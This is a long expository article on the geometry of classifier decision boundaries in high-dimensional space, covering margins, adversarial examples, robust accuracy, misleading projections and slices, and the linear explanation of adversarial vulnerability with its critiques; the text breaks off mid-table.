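# The geometry of classifiers in high-dimensional space: decision boundaries and why small input changes cross them

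## Inputs as points and classifiers as divisions of space

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "ship" for a photograph, or 0 to 9 for a handwritten digit. Each input is represented as a list of numbers, which makes it a point in a space with one axis per number. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces where regions meet are called decision boundaries. Their geometry became a research subject after 2013, when a group of researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make accurate image classifiers give a different label. Geometrically, the image lies close to a boundary and the change moves it across. There are several competing explanations for why a boundary passes so close to nearly every image even though the classifier labels nearly every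 image correctly.

### Images as points

A grey-scale image is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get a range of 0 to 1. Listing the values in a fixed order turns the image into a vector, whose entries are the coordinates of a single point in the input space. Any order works if it is the same for every image, because reordering the axes doesn't change the distances between points.

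Most measurements in this field come from three collections of images. MNIST consists of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so each digit is a point with 784 coordinates. CIFAR-10 consists of colour pictures of animals and vehicles. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the total as 60,000 pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. ImageNet holds larger photographs, which classifiers commonly take in at 224 by 224 pixels in colour, or 150,528 coordinates.

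If each pixel value lies between 0 and 1, the possible images of a given size fill a box with sides of length 1. Most points in the box look like visual noise. With 256 brightness levels per value, the box for CIFAR-10 images contains about 10^7398 images. The dataset contains 60,000 of them, labelled by people.

### Scores, regions and boundaries

A classifier computes a score for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. With two labels, the prediction depends only on f(x), the first label's score at input x minus the second's. The classifier predicts the first label where f(x) is positive and the second where it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0.

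In the simplest case f is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results, and b is a constant called the bias. The boundary is then a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. It is a line in the plane, an ordinary plane in three dimensions, and a 3,071-dimensional hyperplane for CIFAR-10. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, so the shortest way across runs along w. Adding tw to x changes f by t‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖. An input's distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary is called its margin.

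For more than two labels, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between labels i and j as the set of inputs where their scores are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). A third label may score higher than both on part of that set, and crossing that part does not change the predicted label. The decision boundary is the part where i and j tie for the highest score.

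A toy case shows the arithmetic. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, take an image of four pixels with the values (56, 231, 24, 2) and a linear classifier with three labels:

| Label | Weights | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship | 0.0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

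The lecture slide gives 61.95 for the ship because it omits the bias. The prediction is "dog". Subtracting the ship's weights and bias from the dog's gives the hyperplane where those two labels tie. By the formula above, this hyperplane is 142 brightness units from the input. The hyperplane between dog and cat is 149 units away, so the margin is the smaller distance, 142.

The nearest point on the ship's hyperplane, however, has negative brightness values, so it is not an image. No image can score higher as a ship than as a dog, because every dog weight is larger than the matching ship weight and the dog bias is larger than the ship bias. The closest point of the decision boundary inside the box of possible images is a tie between dog and cat, about 165 units away. A search for small perturbations (vectors added to an input to change it) therefore usually keeps the altered image inside the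 box, and the distance it finds can be larger than the margin.

The regions of a linear classifier are convex, which means the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. Each label therefore has at most one region, with no dents or holes. To see why the regions are convex, suppose two inputs both get label i. For every other label j, the score difference fᵢ − fⱼ is positive at both inputs and changes at a constant rate along the line between them, so it stays positive all the way. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, describe each region as a convex polyhedron, the overlap of one half-space for each other label. A classifier with ten labels has at most ten regions, each with at most nine flat walls, even in 150,528 dimensions.

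Such cells are too simple for many tasks. Li and colleagues list arrangements of classes that a linear classifier cannot separate even in two dimensions, including a class that forms a ring around another and a class split into three separate clumps.

A deep network gets past this limit by computing its scores in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). The nonlinear function allows boundaries to bend (or, if it is piecewise linear, to consist of many flat pieces joined at angles) and regions to have dents and holes. Without it, the layers would collapse into one linear map, and the cells would be the convex ones just described. No simple formula gives the margin of a deep network, so researchers search for it. The DeepFool method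 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replaces each score with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the nearest wall of the resulting polyhedron, and repeats until the label changes. The route it finds may not be the shortest, so its length is an upper bound on the margin.

### Small changes and robust accuracy

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The max norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. Raising one value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in both norms. Raising all 3,072 values by 0.1 keeps the max norm at 0.1 but increases the Euclidean norm to about 5.5.

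The most common limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images is a max norm of 8/255, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. That allows every value to move by eight brightness steps, for a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the max norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, since a change to one corner pixel counts for as much as the same change across the whole picture. Straight-line distance can also be the same for very different kinds of change. Li and colleagues show a photograph next to three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original. A norm only approximates what a person would notice, and it works best when the limit is low.

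An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that the classifier mislabels it. Petersen and Zech define this precisely with three conditions: the altered input lies within a stated distance of the original, a person would give both the same label, and the classifier labels the original correctly but the altered version incorrectly. The second condition matters because a large enough change can turn a 3 into an 8. Benchmarks use a distance limit small enough that any change within it should preserve the true label, instead of having a person check each image.

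Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the worst perturbation within the limit. In geometric terms, an input counts towards robust accuracy if it starts on the correct side of the decision boundary and no perturbation within the limit takes it across. Researchers cannot check every such perturbation of an image with thousands of dimensions, so they run strong search methods, called attacks, and count the images on which all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where the known ones failed. The bound has often been loose. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by robust accuracy, uses a standard set of attacks called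 AutoAttack. In a large comparison, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original publications had reported for almost every defence.

Adversarial training is the main method for raising robust accuracy. At each step the training program searches for perturbations that make the network misclassify its training images, then adjusts the weights so that the perturbed images get their correct labels. Paiton and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one trained in the ordinary way and one adversarially, by searching for the boundary around 100 test images:

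| Largest Euclidean change allowed | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |

A Euclidean change of 0.1, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each one by less than half a brightness step. A change of that length can move nearly half of the images that the ordinary network labels correctly across the boundary. A change of 0.5, or a little over two steps per value, can move all of them across.

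Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the inputs but lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and the problem is still far from solved. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at the 8/255 perturbation limit, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Under the same limit, Salvatore and colleagues measured 0% robust accuracy for a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy.

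### The 2013 discovery and the puzzle

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the widely held assumption that a network which labels an image correctly will also label nearby images correctly. They picked an image and a wrong label, then looked for the perturbation of smallest Euclidean norm that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's error on the wrong label, adjusting the weighting to find the smallest change that worked.

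It worked for every image they tried on every network they studied, from small MNIST classifiers, some of them linear, to AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition the year before. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled a range of pictures "ostrich" that it had labelled correctly before they were altered, with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1. Random noise did much less harm. Even when it was strong enough to make MNIST digits hardly readable, about half of them were still classified correctly.

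Networks share some of their flaws even when they have no training images in common. To test whether each network's flaws were its own, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then altered digits to mislead a network trained on the first half and showed them to a network of the same design trained on the second. Perturbations of minimal size, about 0.06 per pixel, mostly worked only on the network they were made for, with 5.9% of the altered digits also misleading the second network. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, the figure rose to 43%.

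The same paper contains an early form of adversarial training, then intended to improve accuracy on unaltered inputs. The researchers kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually refreshed it and mixed it into the training data. This brought the test error of a small MNIST network below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a standard penalty on large weights. The improvement appeared only when they also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of the inner layers.

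Tanay and Griffin named this puzzle the adversarial examples paradox. The classes in image space seem "both well-separated and intersecting everywhere". They seem well separated because the classifier puts almost every test image on the correct side of its boundaries, but they also seem to intersect because each of those images is very close to another that looks nearly identical and gets a different label.

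Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet so densely packed that one lies near every test image, much as a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers) lies arbitrarily close to every point on the number line. Tanay and Griffin turned this analogy into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier has perfect test accuracy, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every number it gets right. Accuracy depends on how much probability lies on the wrong side of the boundary, and margin on how far away that side is, so high accuracy is logically compatible with tiny margins.

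The analogy cannot literally describe a neural network, because a network's scores vary continuously with the input. If the correct label scores strictly higher than every other label at some input, it also does so throughout a small ball around that input, so the margin there is greater than zero. Tanay and Griffin objected instead that the analogy offers no mechanism by which training would produce such a strange set of errors.

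## Where two- and three-dimensional pictures mislead

The usual drawing of a classifier, two clusters of dots with a line between them, can mislead about high-dimensional space. In the drawing, most inputs lie near the middle of their cluster, an input is much closer to its own class than to the other, and an accurate classifier keeps its boundary well away from most inputs. In a space with thousands of dimensions, all three can be false, even for a classifier that is almost always right. Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan warn in *Foundations of Data Science* that intuition from two or three dimensions can be "surprisingly off the mark".

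### Two round clouds

Suppose an input space has 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and contains two equally common classes. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud, where each point is the class centre plus independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The two centres lie on opposite sides of a hyperplane, each 3σ from it, and the line joining them is perpendicular to it.

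The hyperplane misclassifies a point only if noise carries it across, and only the noise along the weight vector w can do that. *High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2026) proves that a round Gaussian has the same bell curve, with spread σ, along every direction in any number of dimensions. An error therefore requires noise of more than 3σ toward the hyperplane, which has a probability of 0.13%, so the classifier is 99.87% accurate in both two and 3,072 dimensions.

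The distances between points do depend on the dimension. The table gives root-mean-square distances from a random point, except in the boundary column. That column gives the average distance to the boundary over all points, counting the distance as negative for misclassified points. The last column gives the chance that a random member of the other class is nearer to the point than a random member of its own class.

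| Dimensions | Own class centre | Same-class point | Other-class point | Boundary | Other class nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4σ | 2.0σ | 6.3σ | 3σ | 1% |
| 100 | 10.0σ | 14.1σ | 15.4σ | 3σ | 17% |
| 3,072 | 55.4σ | 78.4σ | 78.6σ | 3σ | 43% |
| 150,528 | 388.0σ | 548.7σ | 548.7σ | 3σ | 49% |

The impressions are correct for the usual drawing, described in the first row. A point lies closer to its own class centre than to the boundary, and the other class is three times as far away as its own. In 3,072 dimensions, the boundary is about 18 times closer than the point's own class centre and 26 times closer than a typical member of its own class. Classifying a point by comparing its distances to one example of each class is now little better than chance, though the hyperplane still classifies 99.87% of points correctly.

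The classes still form clusters, but only along w, where one class is centred around +3σ and the other around −3σ. Each has a spread of σ, so they overlap little. Averaging also shows the separation. The mean of 5,000 points from one class lies only about 0.8σ from the true centre, compared with 55σ for a single point, because most of the noise cancels. The two class means are therefore about 6σ apart.

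So inputs can cluster on one side of a boundary and still be close to it. To be on the correct side, a point needs a margin that is large compared with the noise in one direction. In a drawing, the margin looks large only if it is large compared with the distances between points, which include the noise in every direction. Moving the centres out to 6σ on either side would cut the error rate to about one in a billion, but a typical point would still be only 6σ from the boundary and 78σ from other points of its class.

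An input can also change label without moving into the other cluster, contrary to what the drawing suggests. In the example, the straight line from a point to a typical member of the other class is 78.6σ long. It runs at about 86° to w, almost parallel to the boundary, and crosses the boundary about halfway, after 39σ. A point moved along w crosses after 3σ, and its position stays the same in all 3,071 directions perpendicular to w.

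### Long distances and right angles

The large distances come from many small contributions. Suppose a noise vector has n independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance σ². Its squared length is the sum of n squares, each equal to σ² on average, so the average squared length is nσ² and the typical length is about σ√n. For two points of the same class, the difference in each coordinate has variance 2σ², which gives a distance of about σ√(2n). For points of different classes, the 6σ between the centres adds 36σ² to the squared distance, giving about σ√(2n + 36). This extra term more than triples the distance when n is 2, but increases it by only about 0.3% when n is 3,072.

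These lengths also vary little. The squared length of the noise has a standard deviation of σ²√(2n), so for n = 3,072 it is about 3,072σ² give or take 78σ². The length itself is therefore about 55.4σ give or take 0.7σ, and this spread stays about the same as n grows. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, checked this by simulation with σ = 1, drawing 100 random points for each of several values of n. The average lengths were 10.10 in 100 dimensions, 100.03 in 10,000 and 1,000.03 in a million, while the variance stayed near 0.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7.

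Almost all of the points therefore lie in a thin shell around the centre. The bell curve's density is highest at the centre, but Vershynin explains that the region near the centre has so little volume that it contains hardly any points. Shrinking a solid shape in n dimensions by 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by 0.99ⁿ. In 3,072 dimensions, the shrunken copy has about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the original volume, and the outer 1% holds the rest.

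Blum and colleagues use the same sums and Pythagoras' theorem to show that two random noise vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With σ = 1, each vector has squared length close to n, and the squared distance between their tips is close to 2n. The two squared lengths therefore add up to roughly the squared distance, so the angle between the vectors must be close to 90°. The cosine of the angle between two random directions has a root-mean-square value of 1/√n. For n = 3,072 that is 0.018, or about one degree away from a right angle. In the plane, by contrast, the smaller angle between two random lines averages 45°.

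In the two-cloud example, the line from a point to its own class centre runs in a random direction, so it is almost perpendicular to w. Nearly all of its 55σ length runs parallel to the boundary, and only about 1σ runs towards or away from it. Similarly, a step of 3σ in a random direction typically changes the distance to the boundary by 0.05σ, compared with 2.1σ in the plane. Tanay and Griffin warn about this beside one of their own drawings, in which the boundary passes close to the data. In the drawing, a small random step is likely to carry an image across the boundary, but in a high-dimensional space it is unlikely to point the right way.

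### Many small changes

The length of a perturbation depends on the same square root. Changing each of n coordinates by ε gives a Euclidean length of ε√n, which is 1.74 for the usual CIFAR-10 limit. For comparison, consider the distance between two points picked uniformly at random from the unit cube, the box of all possible images. The squared difference in one coordinate averages 1/6, so the squared distance averages 3,072/6 = 512, a figure Salvatore and colleagues also use for comparison. The distance is therefore about 22.6, roughly 13 times the length of the largest perturbation within the limit.

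The ratio would be the same for a larger image, because both lengths grow as √n. For an ImageNet photograph at the usual size, they are 12.2 and 158.4. But as the dimension grows, the whole change gets longer relative to each single change. In a two-dimensional drawing, the max-norm limit is a small square around the input, and its corners are 1.4 times as far from the input as the middles of its sides. In 3,072 dimensions, the corners are 55 times as far away as the middles of the faces. Wegner suggests picturing a high-dimensional cube with corners that spike out, although the cube is convex and has no actual spikes.

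The two clouds show how small changes in many coordinates add up. Suppose all the entries of w have the same size, so that every coordinate contributes equally to the classification. The class centres then differ by only 0.11σ in each coordinate, and a classifier that used a single coordinate would be right about 52% of the time. Using all 3,072 raises this to 99.87%. Crossing the boundary from 3σ away takes a change of 0.054σ per coordinate, about an eighteenth of the ordinary variation in that coordinate. In two dimensions, the same crossing would take 2.1σ per coordinate, more than twice the ordinary variation.

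To translate this roughly into brightness, let σ be 0.289, the standard deviation of a value picked uniformly between 0 and 1. For a classifier that makes about one error in 740 inputs, each value must then change by about four steps on the 0-to-255 scale, which is half the usual limit. This ignores any values that would leave the permitted range.

### What a projection conceals

Projections and slices are two common ways to get a flat picture of a high-dimensional space. A projection, like a shadow, keeps two coordinates of each point, possibly after rotating the axes, and discards the others. A slice keeps only what lies in a chosen plane.

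The usual drawing is a correct projection of the two-cloud example onto a plane that contains w. It shows two round clusters with centres 6σ apart, and every dot is at its true distance from the boundary. But the projection discards 3,070 directions in which the points differ, which shrinks the typical distance between two points of the same class from 78σ to 2σ. The boundary then looks far away by comparison.

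Most planes contain no direction close to w. In a projection onto a random plane, the class centres are typically about 0.15σ apart, so the two clusters overlap almost completely. A viewer could easily conclude that no flat boundary separates the classes.

Projections also make an empty centre look full. In *Burning sage*, Laa, Cook and Lee (2020) calculated this effect for points spread evenly through a ball of radius R in p dimensions. The fraction that lands within a distance r of the centre of a two-dimensional projection is 1 − (1 − (r/R)²)^(p/2), while the fraction actually within r of the ball's centre is (r/R)^p. With p = 3,072, about 98% of the points land within a twentieth of the radius in the projection, but only about 1 in 10^3997 are that close in the ball. The researchers used the formula to stretch the centre of such plots. They tested this on 28-by-28-pixel sketches of bananas,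 cacti and crabs, first reduced to the five directions of greatest variation. In the ordinary plots, the cacti crowded the centre and other sketches covered them. The stretched plots showed few points near the centre and made the separation between the classes easier to see.

Paiton and colleagues also point out that distinct inputs can land on the same spot in the picture, so a spot does not correspond to a unique input that one could feed to the classifier. No single label is therefore correct for the spot, since the inputs that land on it may get different ones. *DeepView* (2019), which presents a method for drawing the decisions of deep networks, starts from the same difficulty. According to the paper, an unguided projection of the full decision function would lose a drastic amount of information, and general-purpose methods for flattening data may preserve differences in brightness at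 the expense of differences in what the image shows.

Adding dimensions to the projection helps, but it takes many. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Wegner proves with explicit constants, gives a number of dimensions that is enough for a rescaled random projection to preserve all the distances within a set of points, up to a chosen tolerance. For 60,000 points, the size of CIFAR-10, and a tolerance of 50% either way, the guarantee starts at 2,113 dimensions. The constants are generous and fewer dimensions would probably do, but the lemma gives no such guarantee for a projection to two dimensions.

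### What a slice conceals

A slice preserves distances, and each position in it is a real point of the input space, so a researcher can run the classifier there and colour it by the label the classifier assigns. A slice can still mislead because most of the input space lies outside its plane.

A flat slice can pass through any three points, such as two from one cloud and one from the other, each 3σ from the boundary. These points are about 78.4σ, 78.6σ and 78.6σ apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle in the slice, and the boundary appears as a straight line about 34σ from each corner. The picture is accurate, but each point is only 3σ from the boundary in a direction outside the slice. Slices in random directions are even less informative. In about three out of four random slices through such a point, the boundary is more than 100σ away. Similarly, a network trained to tell two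 concentric spheres apart can look faultless in a random slice and badly wrong in a chosen one.

Data points are also scarce in slices. A plane through the middle of a dataset will usually miss every point, so Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019), in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, give their slices some thickness and include points within a distance h of the plane. They derive the share of an evenly filled ball that such a slice captures. If h is half the ball's radius, the share is 69% in three dimensions, 1.6% in ten and about 1 in 10^28 in a hundred. In thousands of dimensions, a slice would have to be nearly as thick as the ball to contain data.

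When there are only a few dimensions, slices can correct what projections get wrong. A hollow ball and a solid one have similar shadows, but a slice through the hollow one is a ring. Laa and colleagues also looked at boundaries between types of wine, using support vector machines, classifiers that can produce curved boundaries. With three measurements per wine, slicing revealed a spherical boundary around one class that the projection had hidden. With five, the boundary between classes looked almost flat in a projection, but a slice showed that it curved near the centre.

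For image classifiers, the solution is to choose the slice carefully. Paiton and colleagues first search for directions in which the boundary is close to an image, then use one of them as an axis of the slice. They also shade the parts of the plane where pixel values would be out of range. The pictures show real boundary points at their true distances. But because this choice of axis guarantees a close boundary, the slice does not show how common close boundaries are among all the planes through the image.

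### Uses of flat pictures that remain sound

An orthogonal projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two groups of points that are separated in the projection are at least that far apart in the full space. Groups that overlap in the projection may still be separate in the full space. A slice shows only part of the decision boundary, so the distance from an input to the boundary within the slice is an upper bound on the margin. A boundary that looks distant in the slice may come closer to the input outside it.

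Some problems have only one or two dimensions that matter. For a linear classifier with two labels, any plane that passes through an input and is parallel to w also contains the nearest boundary point, so a drawing of that plane gives the margin exactly. Plotting each input's signed distance from the hyperplane on a single line shows the accuracy and all the margins, and the calculation of 99.87% used only these distances.

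A low-dimensional example can also refute a general claim. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes the common explanation that adversarial examples arise because many tiny changes in a high-dimensional input add up to a large change in the output. It describes a toy problem in which every image depends on just two numbers. Infinitely many lines separate the two classes of images equally well, but some pass much closer to the data than others. The article concludes that adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension. The toy problem shows that high dimension isn't necessary, but it can't establish how much dimension contributes in a real network. The example of the two clouds shows that it can contribute a lot. With the same accuracy and the same margin in units of σ, the change needed per coordinate fell from 2.1σ to 0.054σ.

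Drawings are also useful for stating hypotheses. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) presents its theory by contrasting two mental images of how a decision boundary lies around the training data. A sketch can make the contrast clear, but choosing between the images requires measurements in the full input space.

### Real images are not round clouds

The two-cloud example exaggerates the number of directions in which pictures vary strongly. Its noise is independent and equally strong in all 3,072 coordinates, whereas neighbouring pixels in a real picture tend to have similar values. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) notes that adjacent pixels in MNIST are very highly correlated and that the images lie close to simple, low-dimensional surfaces. Vershynin notes that real data often vary strongly in only a few directions, with little more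 than noise in the others. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class at only about 10 to 20, depending on the method.

This brings distances between images closer to those in the usual drawing. Suppose the two clouds had a spread of σ in only 20 directions, including w, and none in the rest. A point would then lie 4.5σ from its class centre, 6.3σ from a typical point of its own class and 8.7σ from a typical point of the other, with the boundary still 3σ away. The classes would be visibly distinct, and the boundary would no longer look so close compared with these distances.

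An attack, however, can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image independently, including in combinations that never occur in photographs. The facts about lengths and right angles therefore apply fully to the space of possible changes around an image, even though images themselves occupy very little of that space.

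## Flat boundaries and the linear explanation

When a boundary is flat, short formulas give the exact size of the smallest change that moves an input across it. The best-known early explanation of adversarial examples rests on these formulas. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that thousands of tiny changes can fool a classifier that sums thousands of weighted coordinates, because the effects of the changes also add up. Tanay and Griffin replied that summing so many coordinates also makes the score of the original input larger. Both arguments are correct, but under different assumptions about the weights and the images.

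### Three distances to a hyperplane

A two-label linear classifier has the score difference f(x) = w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes it by w·δ, the sum of each coordinate's change times its weight, and reaches the boundary when w·δ = −f(x). The smallest such perturbation depends on how size is measured.

Under the Euclidean norm, the shortest path from x to the boundary is parallel to w. Its length, called the margin, is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w.

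Under the max norm, the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any coordinate, so a perturbation of size ε can change every coordinate by ε. The perturbation that changes f most does this, raising or lowering each coordinate according to the sign of its weight. Coordinate i contributes ε|wᵢ|, so f changes by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore |f(x)|/‖w‖₁.

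If only one coordinate may change, the best choice is the one with the largest absolute weight, and the distance to the boundary is |f(x)| divided by that absolute weight.

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). Then f(x) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

| Measure of change | Divisor | Distance | Boundary point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Max norm | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2.86 | (0.14, 1.14) |
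| One coordinate | 4 | 5 | (3, −1) |

In two dimensions the three distances are similar. With 3,072 coordinates they can be very different, depending on how evenly the weights are spread. The next table compares three kinds of weight vector for an input whose margin is 1:

| Weights | Euclidean | Max norm | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal in size | 1 | 0.018 | 55.4 |
| Drawn at random from a bell curve | 1 | 0.023 | about 15 |
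| All zero except one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the weights are equal, changing every value by 4.6 brightness steps is enough to reach the boundary. A single value would have to change by 55 times the whole brightness range, so changing only one value cannot move the image across the boundary.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) gives the general rule behind these formulas. A perturbation of size ε can flip the label if and only if ε times the "dual norm" of w is at least |f(x)|. The dual norm is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change f. It is ‖w‖₁ when size is measured in the max norm and ‖w‖₂ when size is measured in the Euclidean norm. Petersen and Zech add that in high dimensions, if w points in a random direction, the max-norm distance to the boundary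 is very likely to be tiny compared with the Euclidean length of the input.

### The argument from many small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the precision of images. A typical image file stores 8 bits per value, so it discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to a perturbation if it changes each value by less than that.

Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the score by w·η. If each coordinate can change by at most ε in either direction, we can set η = ε·sign(w), which raises each coordinate with a positive weight by ε and lowers each coordinate with a negative weight by ε. Each weight then adds ε times its absolute value to the score, for a total of ε‖w‖₁. This equals εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of coordinates. With m fixed, the change in score grows in proportion to n, while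 the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

If m is 0.01 and ε is one brightness step, the score moves by 0.03 for an MNIST digit, 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 5.9 for an ImageNet photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the image are much stronger. Simple linear classifiers had the same weakness as deep networks, and earlier speculation that the weakness came from deep networks' extreme nonlinearity could not explain why.

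They tested the argument with logistic regression, a linear classifier that also converts its score into a probability, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of the unaltered digits and on 99% after they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the worst-case direction. For a linear classifier, no perturbation with the same max norm does more damage, so only about 1% of the digits were on the correct side of the boundary and more than 0.25 away from it in the max norm.

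A change of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps, too large for the argument from sensor precision to apply. Goodfellow and colleagues instead argued that a classifier should handle changes of this size because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. They also noted that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

The fast gradient sign method attacks nonlinear classifiers by replacing w with the gradient of the training cost, which shows how a small change in each input coordinate would affect the cost. The method takes the sign of each entry in the gradient and multiplies it by ε. It needs only one gradient calculation per image.

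| Classifier | Images | ε | Error on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax (linear scores, ten labels) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% |

The maxout network gave its wrong answers on MNIST with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a much larger network, labeled an ImageNet photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly near their inputs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) considered the linear explanation insufficient in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, because some adversarial examples violate local linearity and less linear classifiers have not been more robust.

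The distance formula also gives an exact form of adversarial training for logistic regression. The worst perturbation always lowers the correct label's advantage by ε‖w‖₁, so the training program can subtract that amount without searching for the worst perturbation. This resembles adding a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, but its effect can fade once the classifier labels the examples correctly by a wide enough margin, while an ordinary penalty continues to apply.

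### Whether the original score keeps pace

An input crosses the boundary only if the shift εmn is larger than |f(x)|, so the important quantity is the ratio of the two. Doubling w and b doubles both the shift and |f(x)|, but every prediction and every distance to the boundary stays the same.

This is the basis of Tanay and Griffin's main objection. The original score is also a sum of n terms. They argued that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as n increases, the score also grows in proportion to n, and the ratio stays constant.

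They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of coordinates by 51. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added random noise of up to 0.05 either way to the pixels of both versions. Then they trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and their weight vectors looked much the same when displayed as images. Moving 99% of the test digits across the boundary required a Euclidean change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The altered digits looked equally distorted at both sizes.

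Their other test was a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images have 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left half and nearly equal weights on the right. To reach its boundary, all 5,000 pixels on the right must change by 0.5, a Euclidean distance of about 35. The right half is then mid-grey, and a person would also place the image between the two classes. These images have nearly 13 times as many coordinates as an MNIST digit, but their max-norm distance to the boundary, 0.5, is at least twice that of almost all the digits in the logistic regression experiment.

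However, the score grows in proportion to n, as the shift does, only if the weights line up with the image. If weights and pixel values are unrelated and the weights are as often negative as positive, most of the terms in w·x cancel and the sum grows only as √n. The weights do line up with the image for the digits, where the weight vector resembles the average 3 minus the average 7.

As a simple model, suppose all n weights have absolute size m, and the centre of a class is displaced from a point on the boundary by d in each coordinate, in the direction given by the sign of that coordinate's weight. The score at the centre is then mdn, and dividing by ‖w‖₁ = mn gives a max-norm distance of d to the boundary. Suppose also that inputs vary independently around the centre in each coordinate, with standard deviation s. These variations partly cancel, so the score has standard deviation ms√n.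 The accuracy therefore depends on d√n/s, while the max-norm distance depends only on d.

| What the added coordinates contain | Accuracy as n grows | Max-norm distance as n grows |
|---|---|---|
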